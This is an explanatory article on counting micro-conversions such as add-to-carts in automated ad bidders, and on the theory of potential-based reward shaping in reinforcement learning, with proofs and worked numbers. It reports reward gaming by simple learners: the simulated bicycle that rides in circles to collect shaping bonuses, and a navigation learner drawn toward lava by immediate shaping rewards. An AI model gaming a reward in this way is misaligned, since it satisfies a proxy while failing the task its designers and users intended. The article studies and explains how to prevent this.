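# Micro-conversion objectives and potential-based reward shaping

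## What is a micro-conversion, and how does an automated bidder use it?

Online advertisers judge a campaign by its conversions, the customer actions they count as successes. For a shop, the conversion that matters is usually a purchase. A micro-conversion is an earlier step towards a purchase, such as an add-to-cart or a sign-up, which the shop records and may also count as a success. The large advertising platforms offer automated bidders, software that sets the bid in each ad auction to maximise the conversions, or the conversion value, that the platform credits to it. Counting add-to-carts gives the bidder many more successes to learn from, but it also changes the quantity the bidder maximises.

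Designers of reinforcement learning systems, which learn from numerical rewards for their actions, face a similar choice. A system rewarded only at the end of a long task may learn very slowly, so designers add smaller rewards along the way. Sometimes the system then collects these rewards instead of completing the task. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved which added rewards are guaranteed not to change the best course of action. How much this result helps an advertiser depends on how automated bidders work.

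### From the auction to the purchase

Suppose an online shop sells tents. Someone searches for "family tent", and before the results page loads, the search engine runs an auction for the ad space on it. In a second-price auction, a common format, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The tent shop wins and its ad appears, which counts as one impression. The shop pays when the person clicks.

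The click leads to the shop's website, where tracking code reports what the visitor does next. For shops built on Shopify, Google sets up a standard list of events to record: page views, product views, searches within the shop, add-to-carts, the start of checkout, the entry of payment details and the purchase itself. If a purchase follows, the ad platform matches it to the click and credits the ad, even if the person would have bought the tent anyway.

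Most visitors stop before the end of that list. Suppose the shop gets 400 clicks a month, of which 32 lead to an add-to-cart and six to a sale.

### How the bidder sets a price

At each auction, the bidder estimates how likely the impression is to end in a credited conversion. Smart Bidding, Google's automated bidder, bases its estimate on signals such as the time of day and the person's device, location, search terms and earlier behaviour. Google's *About Smart Bidding* gives the example of a clothing retailer whose bids depend on whether someone put a product in the cart last week, because that person is more likely to buy soon than someone who did so a month ago. In that example, the add-to-cart helps to predict a purchase but gives the bidder no credit by itself.

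The estimate then becomes a price. Under a target cost per conversion, which Google calls Target CPA (cost per action), the advertiser names the average amount it will pay for a conversion. In *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (2026), a theoretical paper, such a bidder bids

b = μ · t · p

where p is the predicted probability that the impression leads to a conversion, t is the target cost and μ is a multiplier common to all the bidder's auctions. With a target of $40, a probability of one in a thousand and μ = 1, the bid is four cents. If the winner pays its own bid, a thousand such impressions cost $40 and bring one conversion on average, which is exactly the target. A higher multiplier would overshoot the target and a lower one would give up conversions that the target allows, so μ = 1 is the best choice for a bidder with no budget limit in that kind of auction.

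When conversions differ in value, the bidder predicts that value instead of only the probability of a conversion. Google's *About Target ROAS bidding* describes this strategy. ROAS stands for return on ad spend, and a target of 500% means five dollars of sales per dollar of advertising. Under either strategy, the bidder predicts the events that the advertiser has chosen to count. If the advertiser starts counting add-to-carts, p rises for every impression that tends to lead to one, and so does the bid.

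A second mechanism, the pacing controller, keeps adjusting the multiplier because predictions can be wrong, competitors change their bids, and budgets run out. For example, the method in *Constrained Auto-Bidding via Generative Response Modeling* (2026) computes one multiplier at which forecast spending would just use up the remaining budget, and another at which the campaign's overall cost per conversion would just meet the target. It bids with the lower of the two.

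Many companies use a simpler device, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. It compares a measure such as spending so far with its planned value, and adjusts the bid according to the current gap, the accumulated gap and how fast the gap is changing. If the tent shop has spent 30% of its daily budget when the plan called for 40%, the controller raises its bids. A coefficient sets the strength of each of the three responses. Zhou, Loh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest*, point out that no single setting suits hundreds of thousands of different campaigns. They used a reinforcement learning program to choose the coefficients for each campaign once a day, from nine settings close to the standard one. In a seven-day live test, the cost per click fell by 0.25% while revenue stayed about the same.

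Meta's production bidder puts out one number per campaign per minute, and the auction system multiplies that number by the expected conversion rate of each impression. Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies*, used reinforcement learning to tune the couple of dozen parameters of this existing rule. They trained on the records of about 200,000 week-long campaigns in which the ordinary rule had run with small random variations, rather than in live auctions, where a slightly worse bidder can lose millions of dollars within hours. In two live tests, each over some 50 billion impressions, the tuned rule improved Meta's main performance metric by 0.17% and 0.16%. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, attributes the small gain to the quality of the existing rule, and contrasts Meta's system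 with an earlier one at Alibaba, where the learning program set a bidding parameter each hour and used the value of purchases as its reward.

### Why purchases are often too few

The tent shop's bidder has six sales a month to learn from. If sales arrive independently, a count of n sales varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √n. For six sales that is 2.4, or 41% of the count, so the same ads and bids could produce four sales one month and eight the next. The chance variation falls to 18% at 30 conversions and 14% at 50. The bidder also has to estimate how the conversion rate differs between devices, hours and search terms, which is harder because each group has only a sale or two.

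Purchases also come late. For an expensive product, the time from click to conversion, which Google calls the conversion cycle, can last weeks. A bidder that learns only from sales has to wait that long for feedback on its bids, whereas an add-to-cart often follows the click within minutes.

The platforms publish guidance on minimum volumes. Google's figures below come from its Target ROAS page, *About Target CPA bidding*, and *Duration of the learning period for campaigns and what affects it*. Meta's figure comes from Jon Loomer's *Is the Learning Phase 10 or 50 Events?*, which attributes it to the company's documentation.

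| Platform and product | Conversions | What the number governs |
|---|---|---|
| Google Target ROAS, Search and Shopping campaigns | 15 in 30 days | Permission to use the strategy |
| Google Target ROAS, app campaigns | 10 a day, or 300 in 30 days | Permission to use the strategy |
| Google Target ROAS, hotel campaigns | 50 a week | Permission to use the strategy |
| Google Target CPA | None to start; at least 30 advised | Fair evaluation of results |
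| Google, after a change of strategy | Up to about 50, or 3 conversion cycles | Calibration to the new goal |
| Meta, per ad set (a group of ads) | 50 in 7 days | End of the "learning phase" |

Google's rules exclude the tent shop from Target ROAS but not from Target CPA, which an advertiser can start with no conversion history. Google also says that Smart Bidding learns from all of an advertiser's campaigns, so a new campaign doesn't have to start without data. The shop will have more difficulty calibrating the bidding and judging its results. Google advises waiting for 30 conversions to evaluate performance fairly, which would take the shop five months at six sales a month.

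Meta's threshold is not always 50 events a week. Meta's *Ad Campaign Learning Stage Info*, a page for software developers, lists a "FAIL" status for ad sets with too few results and describes a "dynamic" threshold without giving a fixed number. Loomer's own ad account needed only ten events in three days for some weeks, then went back to 50 in seven. *Meta Simplifies Ad Campaigns*, by the marketing firm Mobvista, reports a cut to 25 for most conversion campaigns. Fifty a week is best treated as a rule of thumb, and few small shops selling expensive goods come near it.

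Practitioners respond by counting more frequent events. In Search Engine Journal's *What Marketers Need To Know About Micro Conversions In Google Ads*, Navah Hopkins argues that advertisers with fewer than 50 conversions a month often get stuck with poor bidding strategies, and that counting events such as the start of checkout can help them meet the volume thresholds. Sellers with long sales cycles also get faster signals this way. Hopkins would count only events that show a strong intention to buy, and only in accounts that still have too few real conversions, and would normally exclude video views and page scrolling from bidding.

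For Meta's ads, the agency guide Portent's *Everything You Need to Know About Facebook's Learning Phase* suggests optimising for add-to-carts when an ad set brings fewer than 50 purchases a week. This advice is appealing because an ad set's performance is less stable and its cost per action is usually worse during the learning phase, according to a warning from Meta quoted in Lebesgue's *Facebook Ads Learning Phase*. But an ad set that gets through the phase on add-to-carts has gathered its data on people who fill carts, which helps the tent shop only to the extent that those people also buy tents.

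### Primary and secondary conversion actions

Google Ads lets the advertiser choose which events the bidder optimises for by labelling each conversion action primary or secondary. According to Google's *About primary and secondary conversion actions*, a primary action appears in the "Conversions" column of the advertiser's reports, and the bidder optimises for it as long as the campaign uses the goal (a named group of conversion actions) that contains it. A secondary action appears only in the "All conversions" column, for observation. In the standard Shopify set-up, the purchase is primary and the add-to-cart is secondary, so by default the bidder does not optimise for add-to-carts.

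Custom goals are the exception, because the bidder optimises for every action in them, whatever its label. If the tent shop puts purchases and a secondary add-to-cart into one custom goal and runs a campaign on it, the add-to-cart affects the bids even though its setting is still "observe only". So Hopkins's instruction that micro-conversions have to be primary to affect the algorithm applies only to standard goals, and an advertiser who checks only the labels can misjudge what the campaign is optimising for.

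The bidding strategy determines how much each event counts. Target CPA treats all conversions equally, so an add-to-cart counts as much as a sale. If the tent shop makes both primary, its reports will show 38 conversions a month, 32 of them add-to-carts, and a conversion rate of 9.5%, although the sales rate is 1.5%. Hopkins warns of this inflation, mainly because it makes reports misleading. Under Target ROAS, the advertiser sets a value for each event. Hopkins gives the example of $50 for a product demonstration request, $10 for an e-book download and $1 for a video view. These values rank the events by importance and are not based on sales data.

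An advertiser can also start with a micro-conversion and switch to purchases later. Google's *Changing conversion goals and actions used for Smart Bidding* gives the switch from "Add to cart" to "Purchases" as a typical example and warns that the bidder usually needs one or two conversion cycles to learn the new goal.

### The customer journey as a decision process

We can use reinforcement learning to ask precisely how an extra credited event affects a bidder. Its basic model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

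The tent shop's customer can be in one of four states: *visitor*, *cart*, *purchased* or *left*. At each step, a visitor may fill a cart, leave or remain a visitor, and someone with a full cart may buy, leave or keep the cart without buying. The journey, or episode, ends at *purchased* or *left*. The bidder's action at each step is its bid for the next chance to show this person an ad. A higher bid makes the ad more likely to appear, and the ad may make a purchase more likely. The base reward, before anything is added to it, is the value of the sale, for example $200, on the move into *purchased*, and zero on every other move. The bidder has a limited budget and has to choose where to spend it.

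"Markov" means that what happens next is assumed to depend only on the current state and action. The four states satisfy this assumption only roughly. As in Google's clothing example, a cart from yesterday is more likely to lead to a purchase than a cart from last month, and a better model would give them separate states. Real bidders also work with partial information. Korenkevych and colleagues note that the full state of Meta's market would include every competing campaign, while the bidder observes little beyond its own.

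A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, for instance "bid high for people with a full cart and low for other visitors". To compare policies one needs a score for a whole episode. This is the return, the sum of the rewards with later ones multiplied by powers of the discount factor:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a visitor who fills a cart on the first step and buys on the second brings a return of 0 + 0.9 × $200 = $180. One who buys on the fourth step brings 0.9³ × $200, or about $146, and one who leaves without buying brings nothing. Because chance affects every journey, the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return.

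The discount factor, γ, determines how much weight the bidder gives to later results. Korenkevych and colleagues trained Meta's bidder with γ = 0.9998 per minute, so a conversion a day away keeps about 75% of its weight and one a week away about 13%. Zhou and colleagues set γ to zero at Pinterest, so their program scores each day's choice only by that day's results. In the tent shop's process, a bidder with γ = 0 would give no value to moving a visitor into *cart*, because the sale comes a step later.

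The four-state journey follows a customer and is much simpler than any production system. At Meta and Pinterest, the state instead describes a campaign, including its budget and remaining time, and a customer's history can affect the bid only through the predictions used to set it. Google calls its method machine learning, a broader term than reinforcement learning. The journey is still useful because it includes both the add-to-cart and the purchase in one process, so we can calculate the effect of rewarding the add-to-cart.

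A reward for purchases alone is sparse, meaning it arrives rarely. Counting add-to-carts makes the reward denser by adding a second reward when a shopper moves from *visitor* to *cart*. In reinforcement learning, this second reward is called a shaping reward, usually written F, which a designer adds to the base reward to guide learning. The shop's goal is still sales, so a bidder that perfectly maximises the sum of the two rewards is sure to serve that goal only if every policy that is best for the sum is also best for sales alone.

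## Which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

### The bicycle that went in circles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a well-known failure of a shaping reward. A program had to learn to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal a kilometre away. An untrained program almost never gets that far, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for riding towards the goal. In their first experiments, they did not penalise riding away from it. The program learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It collected rewards on the half of each circle where it was heading towards the goal and lost none on the other half.

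*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture about the 1999 paper of the same name, shows how this happens in a smaller example with numbers. The bicycle is on a row of four positions, with the goal just beyond the fourth. Each move between neighbouring positions gives a reward of −1 in either direction, the move into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). Riding straight to the goal from the first position gives a return of −3 + 100 = 97. Riding one position forward and back before setting off lowers the return by 2.

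Suppose 3 is now added to the reward for each move in the right direction between positions. A move forward then earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a move back still earns −1, so a loop of one move forward and one back earns 1 and leaves the bicycle where it was. The straight ride now has a return of 106. With one loop first the return is 107, and with ten it is 116. No number of loops is best, because another loop always adds 1.

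Discounting prevents this only if it is strong enough. When γ is above about 0.995, a rider at the fourth position, one move from the goal, does better by shuttling back and forth forever than by taking the reward of 100. Values that high are used in practice, for example to train Meta's bidder.

### The theorem and two proofs

The bonus of 3 credits the rider for progress and never debits the rider for losing it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that always does both. Attach to each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential. For each move from a state s to a state s′, add the shaping reward

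F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the base reward R. Then, under conditions on Φ that matter mainly at the end of an episode, every policy that is optimal for R + F is also optimal for R alone, and every policy that is optimal for R alone is also optimal for R + F. The designer chooses Φ, usually as a rough measure of how promising each state is. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that no other form of added reward carries this guarantee for every decision process.

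One proof adds up the shaping rewards over an episode. Suppose the episode has three steps and passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The potential of s₁ appears twice, once as +γΦ(s₁) and once as −γΦ(s₁), and so does the potential of s₂. Both pairs cancel, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). In an episode of T steps, all the potentials in between cancel in the same way, and the sum is

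γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

This is a telescoping sum. The start term, Φ(s₀), is fixed before the first action, so no policy can affect it. The end term, γ^T Φ(s_T), depends on where and when the episode ends, but it is zero if every state where an episode can end has zero potential. In a process that never ends, it approaches zero as T grows if γ is below 1 and the values of Φ stay within fixed limits. In both cases, shaping changes the return of every episode from s₀ by −Φ(s₀). The expected return of every policy therefore changes by the same amount, so a policy that was best before shaping is still best.

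The other proof, which Klassen sets out line by line, compares single actions instead of whole episodes. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action through the values of the actions that can follow it:

Q(s, a) = E[ R + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

E stands for the average over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and inside the brackets add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again:

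Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

The middle terms, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), are the shaping reward F. If we write Q′ for Q − Φ, the equation becomes

Q′(s, a) = E[ R + F + γ max Q′(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation of the process with the shaping reward. For γ below 1 it has only one bounded solution, so Q′ gives the optimal values in that process, and

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

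Because the potential depends on the state and not on the action, it shifts the values of all actions in a state equally, so the best action stays the best. For the case without discounting, Klassen also assumes that every policy eventually reaches the end of the episode and that the end state has a potential of zero.

### The bicycle with a potential

Klassen repairs the bicycle example with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 9 for the goal. Subtracting 9 from each leaves the differences unchanged and gives the goal a potential of zero, as the theorem requires. The positions then have potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0. A move forward gives a reward of 2, as it did with the plain bonus, but a move back now gives −1 − 3 = −4. A loop of one move forward and one back therefore totals −2, the same as before any reward was added.

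| Route from the first position | Return, base reward only | Return with the plain bonus | Return with the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One loop, then the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten loops, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |
| Loops for ever | Falls without limit | Grows without limit | Falls without limit |

The potential adds 9 to the base return of every route that reaches the goal, because −Φ(s₀) = 9. A rider who goes straight to the goal receives 106 under both the plain bonus and the potential. The two schemes give different returns only when a rider turns back.

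With discounting, a loop can earn some shaping reward and still not be worth taking. At γ = 0.99, the move from the first position to the second earns 0.99 × (−6) + 9 = 3.06 in shaping reward, and the move back earns 0.99 × (−9) + 6 = −2.91. After discounting, the loop earns about 0.18. But it also delays the rest of the shaping reward, worth 9 in total, by two steps, which lowers its value by the same 0.18. Bahrpeyma (2026) also notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single moves in a loop may carry positive shaping rewards, but they never make looping more profitable than it was under the base reward.

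### How wrong can the potential be?

Neither proof requires Φ to be sensible. Suppose a designer gets the bicycle's direction backwards and gives the four positions potentials of 9, 6, 3 and 0, with the goal's potential still at 0. Each move between positions now has a reward of −4 if it is towards the goal and 2 if it is away from it. The straight ride has a return of 88 and the ride with one loop 86, so the straight ride is still better by 2.

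This tolerance is useful when the potential comes from a source that nobody can fully check. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes its potentials from an AI model that interprets images and text. It justifies this with the theorem, since the order of the policies stays the same even where the potential is wrong. The guarantee covers only the optimum, however, and *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning without limit. With the backwards potential, a beginner's first steps away from the goal all earn rewards, and only the reward of 100 at the end outweighs them.

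In practice, learners rarely find the best policy, so shaping's effect on the other policies matters too. Some added rewards might keep the best policy in first place but move a poor one up to second. Potential-based shaping can't do this because, as Klassen points out, the identity Q′ = Q − Φ holds for every policy, not only the optimal ones. A policy that falls 2 short of the best return without shaping also falls 2 short with it, as the ride with one loop does in the table. A learner that comes close to the best shaped return has therefore come equally close to the best return on the real task.

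The easiest potential to learn from is the optimal value function, V*(s), which is the expected return from state s under the best policy. For the bicycle, V* is 97, 98, 99 and 100 at the four positions and zero at the goal. With these numbers as potentials:

- a move forward earns −1 + 98 − 97 = 0
- a move back earns −1 + 97 − 98 = −2
- the move into the goal earns 100 + 0 − 100 = 0

Every right move earns zero, and every wrong move earns less. The reward for each move therefore shows whether the move was right, so the learner no longer has to work out which early moves led to a reward much later. In a process with chance events, the same is true of the average reward for each move.

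A designer who knew V* would already have solved the problem, so in practice Φ has to be an estimate of V*. Klassen describes an estimate that Ng and colleagues tested on a square grid, where each step earned a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and otherwise in a random one. A step aimed at the goal brings the agent roughly 0.8 of a square closer on average. They therefore set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a square ten steps away had a potential of −12.5. The estimate ignores the edges of the grid and most effects of randomness, but it substantially reduced the learning time.

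### The end of the episode

Designers most often break the guarantee at the end term, γ^T Φ(s_T). Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with a single choice between two endings, starting from a state with a potential of zero:

- Ending 1 has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, so its shaped return is 1,000γ.
- Ending 2 has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, so its shaped return is 100 + 10γ.

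Ending 2 is better, but Ending 1 has the higher shaped return whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the shaped returns are 900 for Ending 1 and 109 for Ending 2. If both endings have a potential of zero, the returns are 0 and 100, as they should be.

Setting the potential to zero at the end works because the last shaping reward is then −Φ(s), where s is the last state before the end. This reward offsets the accumulated shaping reward if the potential rose during the episode, and makes up the loss if it fell. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward for the last move, but the potentials of the states just before the endings can then distort the choice in the same way. Ng and colleagues had excluded shaping rewards for moves out of goal states, but they did not consider the potential of the goal itself, which enters the reward for the move into the goal.

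Customer journeys at the tent shop end at *purchased* or *left*, so the condition requires both states to have a potential of zero. This applies even though a designer might want to give *purchased* a high potential because it is the desired outcome. Müller and Kudenko (2025) stress in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the reason to prefer a sale to a departure has to come from the base reward, because shaping of this kind can't create it.

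The one exception is that, without discounting, all the endings may share the same nonzero potential, as Grześ shows. This is why Klassen's 9 at the bicycle's only goal did no harm. With discounting, a shared potential C adds γ^T C to the return. If C is positive, this term is larger for shorter episodes, which makes finishing early more attractive, whatever the ending.

Training programs also cut episodes off after a fixed number of steps, often in a non-terminal state. Grześ's rule sets that state's potential to zero in the episode that stops there and keeps its ordinary potential in all others. Without this correction, the error is at most γ^T times the largest potential, where T is the step limit. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) studies a navigation task with a limit of 324 steps, for which the factor γ³²⁴ is a little under 4% at γ = 0.99. The error matters more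 when the limit is short or γ is close to 1.

Setting the potential to zero when an episode ends is correct, but it can produce strange rewards for single steps. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* uses a navigation task with lava, which ends the episode. One potential it tests is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled so that the start has a potential of −1. Halfway to the goal the potential is −0.5, so a step into the lava earns a shaping reward of 0.5, while a step forward earns at most 0.12. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to 1 whether it ends in the lava or at the goal, so only the base reward separates the two outcomes. But a learner that has seen only a few steps has good reason to prefer the lava, because stepping into it earns the larger immediate reward.

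Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode has another drawback when the base reward is zero everywhere except at the goal. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that all episodes that miss the goal then have the same return, so a rider who stops one metre short scores no better than one who never left the start. Shaping can still help a program that learns from each step as it happens, but not one that compares only the returns of whole episodes from the same starting state. The paper's method therefore keeps the original potentials at the final states, which strengthens the effect on learning but gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

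The other condition, that Φ be bounded when γ is below 1, is easier to satisfy. It holds for any process with a finite number of states. It fails if, for example, the potential doubles at every step of an endless process. At γ = 0.9, the end term then grows by a factor of 1.8 per step instead of shrinking to zero.

### Shaping as a first guess

A designer can sometimes get the effect of a potential without adding any reward. Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, keeps a table with an estimate of Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each step, the program corrects one entry:

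Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the program has just received, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compared a learner that receives potential-based shaping rewards with one that receives only the base reward but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. Wiewiora proved that if both have the same experiences, they make the same correction at every step, so their entries for state s always differ by exactly Φ(s).

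The bicycle's first move shows why the two corrections are equal. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, and let the shaped learner start with every entry at 0. When it moves from the first position to the second, it receives a reward of −1 + 3 = 2, and its entry for that move rises from 0 to 1. The learner without shaping starts with −9 in its entries for the first position and −6 in those for the second. The bracket in its formula is −1 − 6 + 9, which is also 2, so its entry rises from −9 to −8 and remains 9 below the shaped learner's.

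The two learners also act alike if they choose actions by comparing the entries for the current state, as most learners do. A common rule is to take the action with the highest entry most of the time and a random action otherwise. Adding the same number to all the entries for a state doesn't affect this choice.

Wiewiora's result helps explain why a wrong potential does no lasting harm. The potential acts as a first guess at the value of each state, and Q-learning reaches the right values from any first guess if it tries every action often enough and α shrinks at a suitable rate. The result also gives a second reason to set the potential to zero at the end of an episode. The true value of a terminal state is zero because no reward follows it. The program never acts there, so it would never correct a different guess.

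If a potential amounts to a change in the starting values, its effect also depends on what those values were. Müller and Kudenko tested this on a 25 by 25 grid, using the optimal value function as a perfect potential. When the table started with zeros, the program found a good route quickly. When every entry started at 1 or −1, it did not settle on one within 100,000 training steps. Right moves earned zero and wrong moves slightly less. With starting values of 1, every action the program tried fell below the ones it hadn't tried, so it had to try them all. With −1, almost any action looked good once tried, so the program kept repeating early mistakes.

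Sources disagree about how far the equivalence extends. In an appendix, *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls its conditions "unrealistically strict" because both learners must have the same sequence of experiences. This seems too harsh for learners that store their estimates in a table. After identical histories, the two learners choose each action with the same probability, so they are equally likely to have any given sequence of experiences. The objection is stronger for learners that use a neural network, because one correction changes the estimates for many states at once. Bahrpeyma accordingly limits the exact result to learners that use a table and choose actions by comparing its entries. It is also difficult to make a large network's initial outputs match a chosen function, so a shaping reward may be the more practical way to give it the same information.

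The equivalence also fails when the designer revises the potential during training, for example because better estimates have come in. A learner receives its starting values only once, and no choice of them can reproduce a potential that keeps changing. The guarantee about the best policy can still hold, but only if each shaping reward uses the potential in force when the learner left the old state and the one in force when it arrived in the new state, so that the terms still cancel in pairs.

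## Why does no other form carry the guarantee?

Potential-based shaping is safe because an episode's shaping total doesn't depend on the route. Ng, Harada and Russell's converse shows that no other form of added reward is safe for every task. If no Φ makes an added reward F equal to γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), then for some transition probabilities and some base reward, no policy that is optimal with F added is optimal for the task itself. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* state the converse in this form.

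### Two routes to the same place

The reason is easiest to see without discounting (γ = 1). Suppose the bicycle reaches a fork from which two roads lead to the same bridge. The main road takes one move, with a shaping reward of 2. The village road takes two moves, with shaping rewards of 1 and 4. The totals differ by Δ = 3. Now choose a base reward that favours the main road, which has the lower shaping total, by Δ/2:

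| Route to the bridge | Base reward | Shaping reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Village road | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The main road is better for the task by 1.5, but adding F makes the village road better by 1.5. What happens after the bridge is the same for both roads, so it can't change the comparison. If the fork is the only choice in this environment, the one policy that is optimal with F is suboptimal for the task. Any base advantage between 0 and 3, not just the midpoint Δ/2, would give the same reversal.

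*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) uses the same construction, with three states and a base reward of Δ/2. Its proof follows the 1999 proof but covers several learners who affect each other's results, as competing bidders do. In that setting, potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no learner can gain by changing only its own. Any other form of shaping may change the equilibrium in some game.

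Now suppose that no such pair of routes exists, so all routes between the same two states have the same total of F. Pick a final state, and let Φ(s) be minus the total of F on the way there from s. A rider who moves from s to s′ collects F(s, s′) and then the total from s′, so

−Φ(s) = F(s, s′) − Φ(s′)

This rearranges to F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the potential form with γ = 1. A designer who treats all routes alike has therefore used a potential, even without knowing the concept.

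With the bicycle's plain bonus of 3, the total bonus depends on the route. Going from the second position to the fourth earns 6 by the direct route and 9 with a detour through the first position.

With discounting, a longer route delays everything that follows, so comparing totals up to the point where the routes meet isn't enough. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) instead compares complete, endless histories, treating a finished episode as an endless stay in its final state. If all histories that start from the same state have the same discounted total of F, then F has the potential form, and Φ(s) is again minus the total from s. The result has a close parallel in physics, where the word "potential" comes from. The energy needed to lift a weight up a hill against gravity depends on the heights of the two ends and not on the path.

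### Rewards for the action itself

A safe F can't depend on the action either. Suppose bids of $1 and $2 would both win an auction and lead to the same next state, and F is larger for the higher bid. The two bids are then one-step routes between the same states with different totals of F. If the base reward is higher for the $1 bid by half the difference in F, adding F makes the $2 bid the better choice. Jenner and colleagues prove this for any action-dependent F by choosing an environment in which both actions always lead to the same state.

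Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan found a way to give advice about actions in 2003. Their potential depends on the state and the action, and the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the next action. The terms in between still cancel, but the start term, −Φ(s, a), now depends on the action that the learner is choosing. As Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) explain in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, the learner therefore has to add Φ(s, a) back to its estimates during training.

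Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 8 on the task and have potentials of 5 and 0. Their values with shaping are 5 and 8, so a learner that compares these numbers picks the worse action. Adding the potentials back gives 10 and 8, so the learner picks the better action. Bahrpeyma concludes that such advice is sound only if it affects the choice of action and not the reward.

### What "only" means

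The converse concerns a guarantee that holds across all environments, so a bonus that isn't potential-based may still do no harm in one environment. Bahrpeyma points out that some readers take the converse to mean that every useful shaping reward has to be potential-based, which is a stronger claim than Ng and colleagues proved.

The bicycle example shows how this can happen. Suppose the bonus for a move forward is 1 instead of 3. A loop of one move forward and one back then earns 1 in bonuses and loses 2 in base reward. The straight ride has a return of 100 and the ride with one loop 99, so the straight ride is still best. But if the penalty for each move were 0.4 instead of 1, a loop would gain 0.2 and the rider would circle forever. Even with the original penalty, the bonus makes the loss from a loop appear to be 1 instead of 2.

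*Robusta* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) relies on another special case. Its program chooses a classifier's input features one at a time. The base reward, given at the end, is a score for how well the classifier works, including on slightly corrupted data. The shaping reward after each choice is the change in that score. This is a difference of potentials, but the potential isn't zero at the end of the episode, so the usual guarantee doesn't apply. The shaping is still harmless here because the changes add up to the final score, which is also the base reward. With γ = 1, shaping therefore doubles the return of every episode and doesn't change their ranking.

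This would not hold with a different base reward. Suppose the designer also subtracts a penalty for each feature. A small set of features that scores 0.80 with a penalty of 0.05 earns 0.75, while a larger set that scores 0.84 with a penalty of 0.12 earns 0.72, so the small set is better. When shaping adds each set's score a second time, the larger set has the higher reward, 1.56 to 1.55.

The 1999 proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about the environment, so it can use one in which the bicycle jumps from any position to any other. A real designer usually knows that such jumps are impossible. Jenner and colleagues show that even if the designer knows exactly which moves are possible, the potential form remains the only safe one, provided that whenever a state can lead to two different next states, different actions could lead to them.

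Knowing something about the probabilities or the base reward can help determine whether a bonus is harmless, and the designer of a bidder knows something about both. For example, no bid, however high, makes a visitor certain to buy. The result about possible moves doesn't use such facts, so it leaves open whether a particular bonus is harmless for a particular shop.

### A test for a fixed environment

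Jenner and colleagues also give a test for when the transition probabilities are fixed but the base reward could be anything. F is safe for every base reward exactly when all policies are equally good with F as the only reward.

If F is safe for every base reward, it is safe for a base reward of zero. Every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero, so every policy must also be optimal under F alone. Conversely, if every policy has the same expected return C under F alone, adding F to any base reward raises the return of every policy by C and keeps their order the same. So an F that is safe for every base reward preserves the whole ranking of policies, not only which policies are optimal.

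MIT's *Recitation 4 Handout* (2022) points out that potential-based rewards pass the test because their terms cancel. The bicycle's bonus of 1 fails because, under the bonus alone, a rider who loops earns more than one who goes straight. Yet the bonus does no harm when each move subtracts 1 from the reward. The test is therefore stricter than necessary for a designer who is sure of the base reward, but it is right for one who might later change it.

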